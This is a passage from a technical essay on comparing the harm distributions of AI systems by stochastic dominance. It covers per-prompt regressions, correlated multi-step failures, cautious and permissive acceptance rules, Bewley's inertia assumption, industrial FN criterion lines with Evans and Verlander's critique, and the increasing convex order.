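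All these guarantees allow ties, so a finding of dominance rules out more frequent disasters but does not guarantee less frequent ones. Suppose a developer changes R so that one minor lapse per 1,000 responses becomes harmless, and everything else stays the same. The new system is stochastically smaller than R and has a slightly lower mean, but it causes serious harm and the worst outcome as often as before.

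### Rescaling and infinite means

If X ≼ Y and g is any increasing function, then g(X) ≼ g(Y). *Some Results on the Primary Order Preserving Properties of Stochastic Orders* (Soltanifar, 2019) lists this among the known properties of the order. It follows from the quantile form, because if X's cost at each rank is no higher than Y's, applying g to both keeps it no higher. An evaluator can therefore replace costs with their logarithms, square them (if they are nonnegative), or stretch the top of the scale without changing the finding.

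This matters most for learned scores. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on pairs of responses using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning comparisons into scores. It sets the probability that an annotator judges one response more harmful than another at 1/(1 + e^{−d}), where d is the difference between their scores. A large difference means that annotators reliably agree about which response is worse, not that it is much worse. For example, almost everyone might agree that a mild insult is more harmful than a polite reply, so the two would get very different scores even though both are nearly harmless. Averaging such scores treats agreement among annotators as an amount of harm, whereas a finding of dominance only requires that the scores put the responses in the right order.

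Dominance can also rank costs with infinite means. Suppose X exceeds t with probability 1/t for every t above 1, and Y exceeds t with probability 2/t for every t above 2. Both means are infinite, and so is every CVaR, so neither measure can distinguish X from Y. But Y is twice as likely as X to exceed any cost above 2, and X is smaller under the dominance test. VaR also distinguishes them, since at the 99th percentile it is 100 for X and 200 for Y. Han and colleagues accordingly define VaR for every random variable but CVaR only for those with a finite mean. This doesn't affect a harm score with a fixed maximum, but it can matter if the cost is money lost or the number of people hurt.

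### Why mean plus standard deviation breaks the order

Some reasonable-looking measures of risk can disagree with dominance. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) describes the mean paired with the standard deviation as the ubiquitous way to balance average performance and risk in machine learning. For costs, the natural version is to add the two and prefer the lower total.

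One system always costs 10, and another costs 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The first has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0, so its score, the sum of the two, is 10. The second has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, so its score is 12. The second system is therefore ranked as riskier, although its cost is never higher than the first system's and is sometimes lower, because the standard deviation counts costs below the mean as well as costs above it.

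Giving the standard deviation a smaller weight doesn't fix this. With a weight of 0.1, a system that costs 0 once in 1,000 times and 10 otherwise scores about 10.02, still higher than the 10 for a system that always costs 10. Han and colleagues work out which measures of spread are safe to add to a mean. The weighted spread must never exceed the distance from the mean to the highest possible cost. In the first example, the standard deviation is 3 and that distance is 1. The ratio of the standard deviation to the distance grows without limit as the zero cost becomes rarer, so no positive weight is small enough. CVaR minus the mean satisfies the condition because CVaR can't exceed the highest cost. Adding half of this difference (at level 0.99) to the mean gives 10 for the system that always costs 10 and 9.5 for the one that costs 10 nine times in ten, which is the right order.

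A risk measure is *monotone* if it never assigns a lower risk to a system whose cost is at least as high in every case. *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization* (2022) states that a measure computed from the distribution alone respects dominance exactly when it is monotone, and that all commonly used risk measures are monotone. Sorting each system's costs shows why monotone measures respect dominance. If A is smaller than R, A's sorted list is no higher than R's at any rank, so a monotone measure gives A's list no higher a risk. Sorting doesn't change either distribution, so the measure gives the original systems the same risks as their sorted lists.

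### Individual prompts and changes in the mix

Comparing sorted lists throws away which prompt produced which cost, and this can hide a severe regression. Suppose a reference and a new system respond to two equally common prompts with these costs:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 10 |
| New system | 9 | 0 |

The reference system's cost is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the new system's cost is 0 or 9 with equal probability. The new system's cost is stochastically smaller, so it passes the test. But everyone who sends prompt 1 used to get a harmless response and now gets one with cost 9.

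The finding also depends on how common each prompt is. If prompt 1 grows to 90% of use, the new system's mean cost is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the reference's is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The new system's cost then exceeds 0 in 90% of cases, compared with 10% for the reference, but only the reference's cost ever reaches 10, so the verdict changes from smaller to incomparable.

The *coupling theorem* makes precise what dominance does guarantee about individual outcomes:

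X ≼ Y if and only if there are random variables X′ and Y′ on the same probability space, with the same distributions as X and Y respectively, such that X′ ≤ Y′ with probability 1.

In other words, it must be possible to pair the two systems' outcomes so that the safer system's cost is no higher in any pair. Soo (2015), in *A monotone isomorphism theorem*, gives a short proof for numerical outcomes. Draw a level U uniformly between 0 and 1, and set X′ = Q_X(U) and Y′ = Q_Y(U). Each has the right distribution, and if X ≼ Y, then X′ ≤ Y′ at every level. Conversely, if X′ ≤ Y′ with probability 1, then Y′ can almost never be at most t unless X′ is too, so F_X(t) ≥ F_Y(t). (The result usually goes by the name of Strassen's theorem, which *Some remarks on associated random fields, random measures and point processes* (2019) calls formally misleading, because Strassen only mentioned it briefly as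 a possible application of another theorem.)

The theorem guarantees that such a pairing exists, but the pairing may match responses to different prompts. Here it matches the new system's 0 on prompt 2 with the reference's 0 on prompt 1, and the new system's 9 on prompt 1 with the reference's 10 on prompt 2, so neither pair is a choice that any user faces.

Some inputs can get worse even when one option dominates the other. The two outcome distributions can't reveal how many, but they do put bounds on the share. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studies this question for experiments on online platforms and for social programmes such as job training, where researchers see each person's outcome under only one of the two options. In the running example, where A gives 60 harmful responses per 1,000 and R gives 100, the bounds are wide. The same two exceedance curves would result if A's 60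 all fell on inputs where R failed too, so that no input got worse, or if they all fell on inputs where R was harmless, so that 60 per 1,000 did.

Evaluators of language models are better placed, since they can run both systems on the same prompt. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, did so for five updates of open-weight models, with randomness in the responses switched off. The updates raised average accuracy across three kinds of task by 4 to 20 percentage points. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, higher accuracy is equivalent to a stochastically smaller cost. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, each new model failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems its predecessor had solved. No single signal they tested reliably predicted which right answers would become wrong after an update.

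Comparing the systems within groups of similar inputs helps only partly. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) points out that a comparison of average effects within a subgroup still doesn't identify the individuals who lose. Comparing distributions within a group has the same limitation if the group contains more than one prompt.

Belzunce and Martínez-Riquelme (2026), in *A new stochastic dominance criterion for dependent random variables with applications*, also object that ordinary dominance ignores how outcomes are paired. Under their criterion, X is smaller than Y if X − Y is stochastically smaller than Y − X. This uses the actual pairs, but it would not catch the problem here. On the two prompts, the new system's cost minus the reference's is 9 and −10, and the reverse difference is −9 and 10. When sorted, the first pair of differences is (−10, 9), which is lower than (−9, 10)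 at both ranks, so the new system passes again because a gain of 10 on one prompt can still make up for a loss of 9 on another.

A stricter requirement does rule out such trades. Suppose the new system's cost is stochastically smaller than or equal to the reference's on every prompt separately. The randomness then comes only from sampling the response. If prompt i has share pᵢ of the mix, the overall exceedance probability is

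P(X > t) = Σ pᵢ × P(Xᵢ > t).

Each term for the new system is no larger than the matching term for the reference, so the sum is no larger either, whatever the shares are. A system that dominates within every prompt therefore dominates under any mix of prompts. Conversely, a system that dominates under every mix must dominate within every prompt, because a mix can consist entirely of one prompt. The new system in the example fails this stricter test on prompt 1.

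Testing every prompt separately takes many responses per prompt, and users will send prompts that no evaluator has tried. A more practical compromise is to require dominance within each broad category of input. The finding then holds if the shares of the categories change, but may not hold if the mix inside a category changes. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives a case where testing by category would have mattered. Between two generations of GPT models, the share of attacks that succeeded rose by 18% for prompts that combined text and images but fell by 4% for text alone. If those figures are percentage points, the newer generation looks safer when fewer than about 18% of prompts are multimodal and less safe when more are.

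### Harm that accumulates over several steps

A system that passes the test on every step of a task can still do worse on the task as a whole. Suppose a task has two steps and each failure costs 1. Under the reference, each step fails with probability 0.1, independently of the other. Under the new system, each step fails with probability 0.09, but the failures are perfectly correlated, so either both steps fail or neither does. Each step is safer under the new system. The totals are:

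| Probability of | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| New system | 0.91 | 0 | 0.09 |

The new system has the lower mean total, 0.18 against 0.20, because means add regardless of correlation. It is also less likely to have any failure. But both steps fail together with probability 0.09, compared with 0.01 for the reference, so neither total dominates the other. If the second step is a safeguard meant to catch errors in the first, only a double failure does damage, and the new system is nine times as likely to cause it.

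Independence rules this out. If X₁ ≼ Y₁ and X₂ ≼ Y₂, X₁ is independent of X₂, and Y₁ is independent of Y₂, then

X₁ + X₂ ≼ Y₁ + Y₂.

Soltanifar proves that adding the same independent quantity Z to both sides preserves the order. For any fixed value z of Z, the sum X + Z exceeds t exactly when X exceeds t − z, which is no more likely than Y exceeding t − z. Averaging over z preserves the inequality. Replacing X₁ with Y₁ and then X₂ with Y₂ gives the rule for two steps, and repeating the argument extends it to any number. Multiplying both sides by an independent nonnegative quantity also preserves the order. For example, if the cost is harm per user, an evaluator can multiply it by an uncertain number of users, provided that number has the same distribution for both systems and doesn't depend on the harm per user.

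Soltanifar also shows that the addition rule can fail without independence. Let X and Y be independent normal variables with means 0 and 1, each with variance 1/2, so that X ≼ Y, and add Z = −X to both. Then X + Z is always 0, while Y + Z = Y − X is negative about 16% of the time, so the order no longer holds.

The rule holds whenever the steps depend on each other in the same way under both systems, even if they aren't independent. Depending in the same way means that the same joint draw of levels (U₁, U₂) can generate both pairs of costs through their quantile functions. The new system's cost is then no higher at either step in any joint draw, so its total is no higher. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the steps are independent under one system and perfectly correlated under the other.

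Even if the evaluator knows nothing about how the steps depend on each other, the findings for the single steps limit the worst case. *Ordering and Inequalities for Mixtures on Risk Aggregation* (2020) compares the highest value that a monotone risk measure can take over all forms of dependence. This worst-case value is no higher for the system whose steps are all stochastically smaller. In the example, the probability of a double failure could be as high as 0.09 for the new system and 0.10 for the reference. But the reference's steps are independent, so its true probability is only 0.01, and comparing the worst cases is of little help in choosing between the systems.

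It is safer to define the outcome as the whole task and score its total harm, because the cost distribution then includes the correlation between steps. This approach needs more testing, since each complete task yields only one cost.

### Comparison with an unsafe reference

Dominance only compares two systems, so finding that one is safer doesn't show that either is safe. System A still produces the worst outcome in 3 of every 1,000 responses, or 3,000 times a day at a million responses a day.

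*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* also reports that the attack success rate fell by 7% between generations of Pixtral models, though Pixtral was the highest-risk family in both rounds of testing. Over the same period, the rate rose by 10% for Claude models, which still had the lowest expected harmfulness. A rule that compared each family's success rate only with its predecessor's would therefore approve Pixtral and reject Claude.

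A predecessor can also be a poor reference if it was less safe than the model before it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their predecessors on the same scenarios, and four of the nine had higher violation rates. The largest increase, for Grok, was 22.8 percentage points. A later Grok model could violate constraints 20 points more often than the older of those two versions and still be judged safer than its immediate predecessor.

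If the reference R is known to produce the worst outcome at most 5 times per 1,000, or to have a CVaR of at most 30, then any system that is stochastically smaller than R meets the same limit. Dominance is a relative finding, so any conclusion it supports about absolute safety depends on what the evaluator already knows about R.

### Harms outside the cost score

The test compares scores, so it can't detect a harm that the scores leave out. Suppose a cost model reliably detects insults but gives a cost of 0 to a confidently wrong drug dose. The reference insults users in 100 responses per 1,000 and never gets a dose wrong. The new system insults users in 50 and recommends a dangerous dose in 30. On the recorded scores, the new system is stochastically smaller, and more data will only make the evaluator more confident of this. The finding holds under any increasing rescaling of the scores,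 so it doesn't depend on their units, but it may not hold if they rank responses in the wrong order. Rescaling can't correct the order, because an increasing function gives the same value to two responses with the same score.

Nitsure and colleagues note that traditional automatic metrics for language models sometimes correlate poorly with human judgment. Chittepu and colleagues use the same cost model in training and in their main test of harmlessness, so any harm the cost model misses goes uncounted in both. They also had a different language model judge responses to a separate set of harmful prompts, which is a useful check if the two models don't miss the same harms.

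Training on comparisons can also make costs hard to compare across prompts. If annotators only compare two responses to the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on score differences within each prompt. Adding 5 to every score on one prompt leaves those differences unchanged, so the comparisons alone can't determine how the scores on different prompts line up. Labels that mark single responses as safe or unsafe can reduce this ambiguity, as can using one network to score every prompt, but any that remains can change whether one system dominates the other. In the two-prompt example, adding 5 to the scores on prompt 1 changes the reference's costs to 5 and 10 and the new system's to 14 and 0, and the two systems become incomparable. Invariance to rescaling doesn't prevent this, because it holds only when the same function is applied to all costs. The shift doesn't affect dominance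 within each prompt, because it moves both systems' costs on that prompt by the same amount.

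## Choosing the reference and the default for an acceptance rule

The dominance test has four possible verdicts, but a developer or regulator who acts on it can only adopt the new system or keep the old one. "Smaller" and "equal" point to acceptance, and "larger" points to refusal. "Incomparable" points to neither, so an acceptance rule needs a default for that case. The rule also needs a reference, and the definition of dominance doesn't determine the reference or the default.

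### Two rules from one partial order

Let X be the new system's cost and Y the reference's.

- The *cautious rule* accepts the new system only if X ≼ Y.
- The *permissive rule* accepts the new system unless X is strictly larger than Y.

The cautious and permissive rules differ on exactly the pairs that dominance leaves unranked. Both accept A as a replacement for R, but only the permissive rule accepts B, which dominance doesn't rank against R.

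The cautious rule accepts a system if its expected loss is no higher than the reference's under every increasing loss function. The permissive rule accepts a system whose cost distribution has changed if its expected loss is lower than the reference's under at least one such function. The gap between the rules grows with the number of grades. By Fried's formula, two uniformly random distributions over k grades are comparable with probability 2/k, and either one is equally likely to be the smaller. The cautious rule therefore accepts a random system with probability 1/k, and the permissive rule with probability 1 − 1/k. With a hundred grades, these probabilities are 1% and 99%.

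Neither default suits all incomparable pairs. Take two more candidates, C and D, whose responses are all either harmless or the worst outcome on the scale:

| Responses per million with cost above | 0 | 1 | 10 | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference R | 100,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 0.57 |
| System C | 5,001 | 5,001 | 5,001 | 0.25 |
| System D | 99,999 | 99,999 | 99,999 | 5.00 |

C removes all of R's minor lapses and serious harms but adds one worst outcome per million responses. The cautious rule rejects C, although an evaluator who keeps serious harm at 10 would prefer R only if they counted the worst outcome as more than 320,000 times as bad as a minor lapse. The permissive rule accepts D, which has one fewer harmful response per million than R but produces the worst outcome 20 times as often.

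C and D are both incomparable with R, so a rule based only on the dominance verdict must treat them alike. Accepting C and refusing D requires a further assumption, such as a limit on the weight given to the worst outcome.

### Drift under the permissive rule

The permissive rule has another problem, which appears only over several replacements. Suppose a developer uses three systems in turn, and each has two equally likely costs:

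| System | Lower cost | Higher cost | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Second | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 1 | 11 | 6 |

The second system has a higher minimum cost than the first (4 against 0) but a lower maximum (5 against 10), so the two are incomparable. The third has a lower minimum than the second but a higher maximum, so those two are also incomparable. The permissive rule therefore accepts replacing the first system with the second, and then the second with the third. But the third is worse than the first at every quantile, so the same rule would have rejected replacing the first with the third directly.

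The developer can continue to (5, 6) and then to (2, 12), and every further pair of steps adds another 1 to both costs.

Each step has a reasonable defence. The first lowers the mean cost from 5 to 4.5, and the second halves the share of responses with a cost above 3. The drift is possible because these defences use different loss functions. Under any single strictly increasing loss function, the third system has a higher expected loss than the first, so at least one of the two steps raises the expected loss.

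The cautious rule can't drift in this way, because if every new system is smaller than or equal to its predecessor, transitivity makes the last one smaller than or equal to the first. This protection depends on using the same mix of inputs and the same cost scale in every comparison. In the earlier example, the first system costs 0 on prompt 1 and 10 on prompt 2, and its successor costs 9 and 0. If the prompts are equally common, the cautious rule accepts the successor. If the next evaluation leaves out prompt 2, a third system that costs 1 on prompt 1 and 11 on prompt 2 also passes, because 1 is below 9, even though it is worse than the first system on both prompts.

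A developer who prefers the permissive rule can stop the drift by comparing each candidate with every system used so far and refusing it if it is larger than at least one of them. This check catches the third system in the example. The developer must keep the old cost distributions and rerun the old systems whenever the mix changes. The check doesn't help against D, which does all its damage in one step.

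### Bewley's inertia assumption

The cautious rule has a close counterpart in economics. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002, first circulated in 1986) studies people who can't assign a single probability to an uncertain event. They consider a set of probability distributions and prefer one gamble to another only if its expected value is higher under all of them. These preferences are incomplete for much the same reason that dominance is, except that the disagreement is between probabilities rather than loss functions.

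To this Bewley adds the *inertia assumption*: there is a status quo, and the person leaves it only for an alternative that they prefer. The cautious rule does the same with the reference as the status quo. (It also accepts a system with an identical cost distribution, which Bewley's version would not, but nothing here depends on that.)

The inertia assumption answers a standard argument against incomplete preferences. Someone who chooses haphazardly between incomparable options might pay a small fee to trade A for B, then trade B for C and C for A, losing a little money each time around. Economists call this a money pump. The drift example has the same structure, because the third system is the first with a cost of 1 added to each outcome. Inertia prevents these trades because each accepted option becomes the new status quo, and the person never leaves it for an incomparable one.

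Bewley treats inertia as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it, so choosing an option incomparable with the status quo would be equally rational. The money-pump argument gives only limited support to the cautious rule, because a permissive developer who checks candidates against all earlier systems also avoids the pump. A better argument for caution is that a new system's worst failures are often less well understood than the old one's. But this argument is weaker when the old system is doing a lot of harm. The people who receive harmful responses have no reason to care that R came first, and refusing C means accepting almost 95,000 avoidable harmful responses per million.

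Inertia also makes the final choice depend on the starting option. As Bewley points out, two people with the same preferences may settle on different options, and neither would want to move. In the running example, a developer who uses R can move to A, but one who already uses B has to stay with B even if A is available.

The order in which candidates arrive also matters. Suppose a system costs 5 or 10 with equal probability. Candidates with equally likely costs (5, 9) and (0, 10) are both smaller than the original. If (5, 9) arrives first, the developer adopts it and must later refuse (0, 10), because 10 is above 9. The developer then misses a reduction of 2.5 in the original average cost after accepting one of 0.5. Both candidates would have passed if the developer had kept comparing them with the original system.

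### Previous model, human performance or fixed curve

Using the original system as a permanent reference allows backsliding. A developer who has improved from (5, 10) to (0, 1) could go back to (5, 9) and still pass. One remedy is to require a candidate to be smaller than or equal to the original and not larger than the system now in use. Small improvements then don't block large ones, and drift can never take the developer above the original exceedance curve.

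The *previous model* is the easiest reference to obtain. The developer can run it on the same prompts as the candidate and grade both with the same cost model. Its main weakness, as the Pixtral and Grok results showed, is that beating an unsafe predecessor is weak evidence that the candidate is safe. The rule can also be too strict. If the previous model refuses every request, and the cost scale ignores unhelpfulness, its cost is always 0. The cautious rule then rejects every successor that ever causes harm, however useful it is.

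*Human performance* is a natural reference when a system takes over work that people do, such as driving, where researchers compare the crash records of driverless cars with those of human drivers. But it combines people who differ in how careful they are. Suppose half of them cause serious harm in 2 of every million tasks and the other half in 10. The combined rate is 6 per million, so a system with a rate of 5 looks safer than people at this threshold. But if the people who hand over their work are mostly the careful ones, serious harm goes up. The evaluator has to decide whether the reference is everyone who does the work, the people the system will actually replace, or a competent professional. The tasks must match too, because people may have handled harder cases than the system will.

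A *fixed curve* doesn't require an existing system. On the four-grade scale it is a list of three limits, say 80, 20 and 4 responses per 1,000 above costs 0, 1 and 10. A, with 60, 15 and 3, meets all three. R exceeds every limit, and B exceeds the last one. The test is the same as before, because any such list that never increases from one threshold to the next is the exceedance curve of some distribution, even if no system has that distribution. A fixed curve can't drift and supports a claim about absolute safety, but someone has to justify every number in it.

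Only the cautious rule makes much sense with a fixed curve, because the permissive rule would accept a system that stayed strictly below one limit and broke all the others.

### Frequency–number lines in industrial safety

Regulators of chemical plants and other hazardous sites have used fixed curves for decades. Let H(N) be the frequency, per year, of accidents that kill N or more people. Engineers call this frequency F and plot it against N on logarithmic axes, which gives an *FN curve*. (The letter H avoids confusion with a CDF.) A *criterion line* L(N) sets a limit for every N, and a site meets the criterion if

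H(N) ≤ L(N) for every N.

Most lines have the form c/N^α, which is a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes. A larger α therefore limits large accidents more tightly relative to small ones.

Britain's official criterion is a single point. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. It applies to a single major industrial activity. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the agency has since withdrawn, extends the point to a line with slope −1. Since 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, the line is 0.01/N. The guidance also assumes a second boundary a hundred times lower, below which the risk is broadly acceptable. Between the two boundaries, operators must show that they have reduced risks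 as far as is reasonably practicable. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".)

The Dutch line for hazardous installations is 0.001/N² per installation per year, as *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, an article on Dutch flood policy, reports. Regulators first developed it for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas. The highest yearly frequencies under the three lines are:

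| Deaths in one accident | British limit of tolerability | British lower boundary | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |

The Dutch line is numerically stricter than the British limit by a factor of 10N, but the two have different functions. A British site above the limit is intolerable in principle, while *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* describes the Dutch line as a reference value with no legal force of its own. Dutch authorities could accept risks above it if they gave proper reasons, and they also had to justify increases in risk that stayed below it. The Netherlands has since changed its approach. *Animatie Aandachtsgebieden Omgevingsplan*, from IPLO, the Dutch government's information point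 on environmental law, presents "attention areas" as a new way of handling group risk. These are areas around a hazard where planners who want to build need to consider protection against dangers such as fire.

The lines show that fixed curves and existing systems overlap as references. The British point comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements, so the limit is in effect one site's risk, fixed and applied to other sites. In the Netherlands, the existing situation can become the reference again where the risk is already above the line. In such cases, Provincie Zuid-Holland (2024), a provincial government, advises that new developments should preferably reduce the risk, or at least not increase it.

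FN lines bound frequencies, not probabilities. An exceedance probability describes one outcome and can't be more than 1, whereas a frequency counts events per year and grows with the amount of activity. The TU Delft textbook chapter *Safety Standards* gives the example of a car with a technical fault. The fault kills an average of 0.01 people per year if 1,000 people buy the car and 100 if 10 million do, although each driver's risk is the same.

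The difference hardly matters for very rare accidents within a single year, because the probability of at least one accident is almost equal to the frequency. It matters more when use changes. If A replaces R and people use it twice as much, A is still smaller than R per response but larger per year. An evaluator who cares about total harm should therefore compare yearly frequencies at the expected level of use.

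### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that the lines can lead to unreasonable conclusions and are inconsistent. They propose that regulators minimize expected disutility instead, meaning the average harm from accidents. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the argument in terms of one number,

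v = the largest value of H(N)/L(N) over all N.

A site meets the line exactly when v is at most 1, so the result depends only on the point where the curve is highest relative to the line.

Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* shows how much this can hide. With the line 0.01/N, a site whose accidents all kill the same number of people just meets the criterion when it causes 0.01 deaths per year on average, whatever that number is. If another site's curve touches the line at every N from 1 to 1,000, its average is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075 deaths per year. Both sites have v = 1, although the second causes about 7.5 times as many deaths as the first. Dominance would rank this pair, since the first site's curve is nowhere above the second's. The difference is lost because the regulator compares each site only with the line.

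The charge of inconsistency is more serious. Consistency, as Evans and Høj define it, requires that if two systems are just tolerable separately, the two together are also just tolerable. They take the line 1/N and two systems:

- System 1 has 0.1 accidents per year, each with 10 deaths. At N = 10 its frequency equals the limit, so v = 1.
- System 2 has 0.01 accidents per year, each with 100 deaths. At N = 100 its frequency equals the limit, so v = 1.

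Combining the systems adds both their frequencies and their limits, so the line becomes 2/N. The combined frequency is 0.11 for 10 or more deaths and 0.01 for 100 or more, against limits of 0.2 and 0.02. The ratios are 0.55 and 0.5, so v = 0.55. Two systems that were each right at the line are now well within it, although nothing physical has changed.

Raising both frequencies by 50% makes the problem clearer. Each system alone then has v = 1.5, which is intolerable, but the two together have v = 0.825, which is tolerable.

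The reverse can't happen, because if two curves are each within their own lines, their sum is within the sum of the lines. The trouble comes from how the criterion treats crossings. With its frequency raised by half, system 1 is above its line only from 7 to 10 deaths, and system 2 only from 67 to 100. Both curves cross their lines, so dominance doesn't rank either curve against its line, and the criterion counts both as failures. Curves that are above their lines everywhere would stay above after merging. The permissive rule would have the opposite problem. One curve that is too high only for small accidents and another that is too high only for large ones would both pass, but their sum could be too high everywhere.

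### Splitting and merging activities

In practice, regulators often apply the same line to every company or site, without adding the limits when activities merge. The rule is then inconsistent in a simpler way, because merging two tolerable systems can produce an intolerable one. If the two systems in the example merge and still face the line 1/N, their combined frequency of 10 or more deaths is 0.11, which is above the limit of 0.1. The owner could make both systems tolerable again by splitting the company.

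Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on Dutch safety policy, reports Evans and Verlander's example of two airlines, in which redistributing activities between the companies can change whether their risks are acceptable. It adds that splitting a large plant into smaller legal entities may have the same effect. Dutch rules at first made this difficult, because a separate limit on the risk to any individual also protected neighbouring plants. Two halves of one site would almost certainly have exposed each other to too much risk, and one would have had to close. The government dropped this protection for neighbouring plants in 2004.

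The unit can be a distance as well as a company. The Dutch limit for transporting hazardous materials was 0.01/N² per kilometre per year. Jongejan compares two 25-kilometre routes. On the first, every kilometre just meets the limit. On the second, one kilometre exceeds it fivefold and the rest carry very little risk. The first route passes the per-kilometre test and the second fails, even though the second has the lower FN curve over the whole distance.

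Adding the curves is correct only if the accidents don't coincide. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* illustrates this with two areas protected by dikes, where each floods with probability P and a flood kills N people. If they never flood together, the country faces N deaths with probability 2P. If they always flood together, it faces 2N deaths with probability P. The average is 2PN deaths in both cases, and a limit line with slope −1 gives the same result for both. Under the steeper Dutch slope of −2, the highest acceptable P is half as large when the floods coincide. The article reports a proposal to judge each protected area separately, partly because Dutch flood standards already work that way, but notes that a larger unit would account for floods that strike several areas at once.

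### Replies in defence of the lines

Defenders of the lines mostly accept the logic but reply that the lines are still useful. HSE concedes that the method has drawbacks but calls it "a helpful tool if used sensibly", and presents its criteria as guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* accepts that a theoretical link with expected utility may be impossible, but finds that the lines have been practical in Dutch policy. Jongejan sees them as a rough way to balance risk against other interests, and suggests adjusting them to the cost of reducing risk in each activity.

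HSE also limits splitting by defining the unit in advance. A "single major industrial activity" can be all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, a whole cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. This stops an operator from dividing a site on paper into separate assessments, but it doesn't settle what should happen when a company sells half the site.

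The deeper disagreement is about how to weight accidents of different sizes. Average harm can be added up across systems, so judging systems by it gives consistent results however they are grouped, provided the limits are added up too. But calculating it requires a disutility function, a measure of how much worse one accident is than another. Jongejan gives an example where this approach conflicts with a limit line. Suppose a site is just acceptable with a yearly probability of 0.01 for an accident with 10 deaths and 0.0001 for one with 100 deaths. The owner then eliminates the larger accident. If disutility is the square of the number of deaths, the two accidents contributed equally to the total, so the evaluator should now let the probability of the smaller one double to 0.02. A line drawn through the original curve allows only 0.0101.

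Someone who knows the right disutility function should make that trade and doesn't need a line. But HSE points out that adding up or comparing such risks may require weighting factors, for example for the death of a child as against that of an elderly person, and that no generally accepted values exist. That lack of agreement is also the reason for using dominance. Dominance justifies treating a curve that lies below the line as a pass under any weights. Evans and Verlander's objection applies to treating a crossing as proof that a site is too dangerous, which dominance doesn't justify.

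Drawing a line also involves weights. For sites with accidents of only one size, Høj shows that a slope of −α amounts to a disutility proportional to N^α. If one death counts as a loss of 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of −2 implies that an accident with 1,000 deaths costs about 7 trillion francs. A slope of −3 implies about 7,000 trillion, far more than the world's yearly output. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents directly instead of building them into the slope.

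HSE later moved towards Evans and Verlander's position. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE noted that recent research had questioned giving extra weight to large accidents, and told inspectors to rely on "potential loss of life", the average number of deaths per year. That average doesn't depend on how one groups the activities. It is also the same whether 100 people die in one accident or in 100 separate accidents.

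## Ranking the pairs that dominance leaves open

A rule based only on dominance can't accept system C without also accepting D, which is far worse. Cen and colleagues give two reasons why machine learning has made so little use of dominance, which are that it is only a partial order and that it is difficult to compute. Several methods rank some or all of the incomparable pairs. When the CDFs cross, each system has the lower expected loss under some increasing loss function, so any method that picks one system goes against some of these loss functions, and the methods differ in which ones.

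### The increasing convex order

The mildest extra assumption is that each further unit of cost matters at least as much as the one before it. A loss function with this property is convex, which means its slope never falls. X is smaller than Y in the *increasing convex order* if X's expected loss is no higher than Y's under every increasing convex loss function.

The test uses the *expected excess* over a threshold t, which is the average of (X − t)₊, where (x)₊ stands for x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Dentcheva and Yi define the order by the condition

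E[(X − t)₊] ≤ E[(Y − t)₊] for every t.

These functions are enough because every increasing convex loss function on a graded scale is a constant plus a sum of terms a × (c − t)₊ with a ≥ 0. The first term sets the slope of the first step, and each later term increases it. The order is second-order dominance restated for costs. *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* (2026) states that it is equivalent to having a CVaR that is no higher at every level.

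The expected excess over t is the area under the exceedance curve to the right of t. For graded costs, it changes linearly in t between neighbouring grades, so checking it at the grades is enough.

| Total excess per 1,000 responses over | 0 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference R | 570 | 470 | 200 |
| System A | 315 | 255 | 120 |
| System B | 485 | 455 | 320 |

The order ranks some pairs that dominance leaves unranked. In the drift example, the first system's equally likely costs were 0 and 10, and the second's were 4 and 5. The second system has the lower expected excess over every threshold below 10, so it counts as safer. The third system, with costs of 1 and 11, has a higher expected excess than the second over every threshold below 11. A developer who used this order would have accepted the step from the first system to the second and refused the step from the second to the third.

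It can also rank two different distributions with equal means, which first-order dominance never does. *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* describes this as comparing dispersion at a fixed mean. The riskier distribution is then the safer one plus noise that averages zero at every cost level. If two models trained under Safe RLHF both end up exactly at the cap on average cost, this order may still rank them.

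B and R remain unranked because B's expected excess is lower for thresholds below 2 but higher for thresholds between 2 and 50. The comparison is between means at the lowest threshold and between tails at the highest ones, so a system with a lower mean and a heavier tail than its rival cannot be ranked against it, even when the tail hardly matters. For example, system V, with costs distributed as N(−10, 2), is incomparable with U, whose costs are N(2, 1), because V's larger spread gives it the larger expected excess at high enough thresholds.

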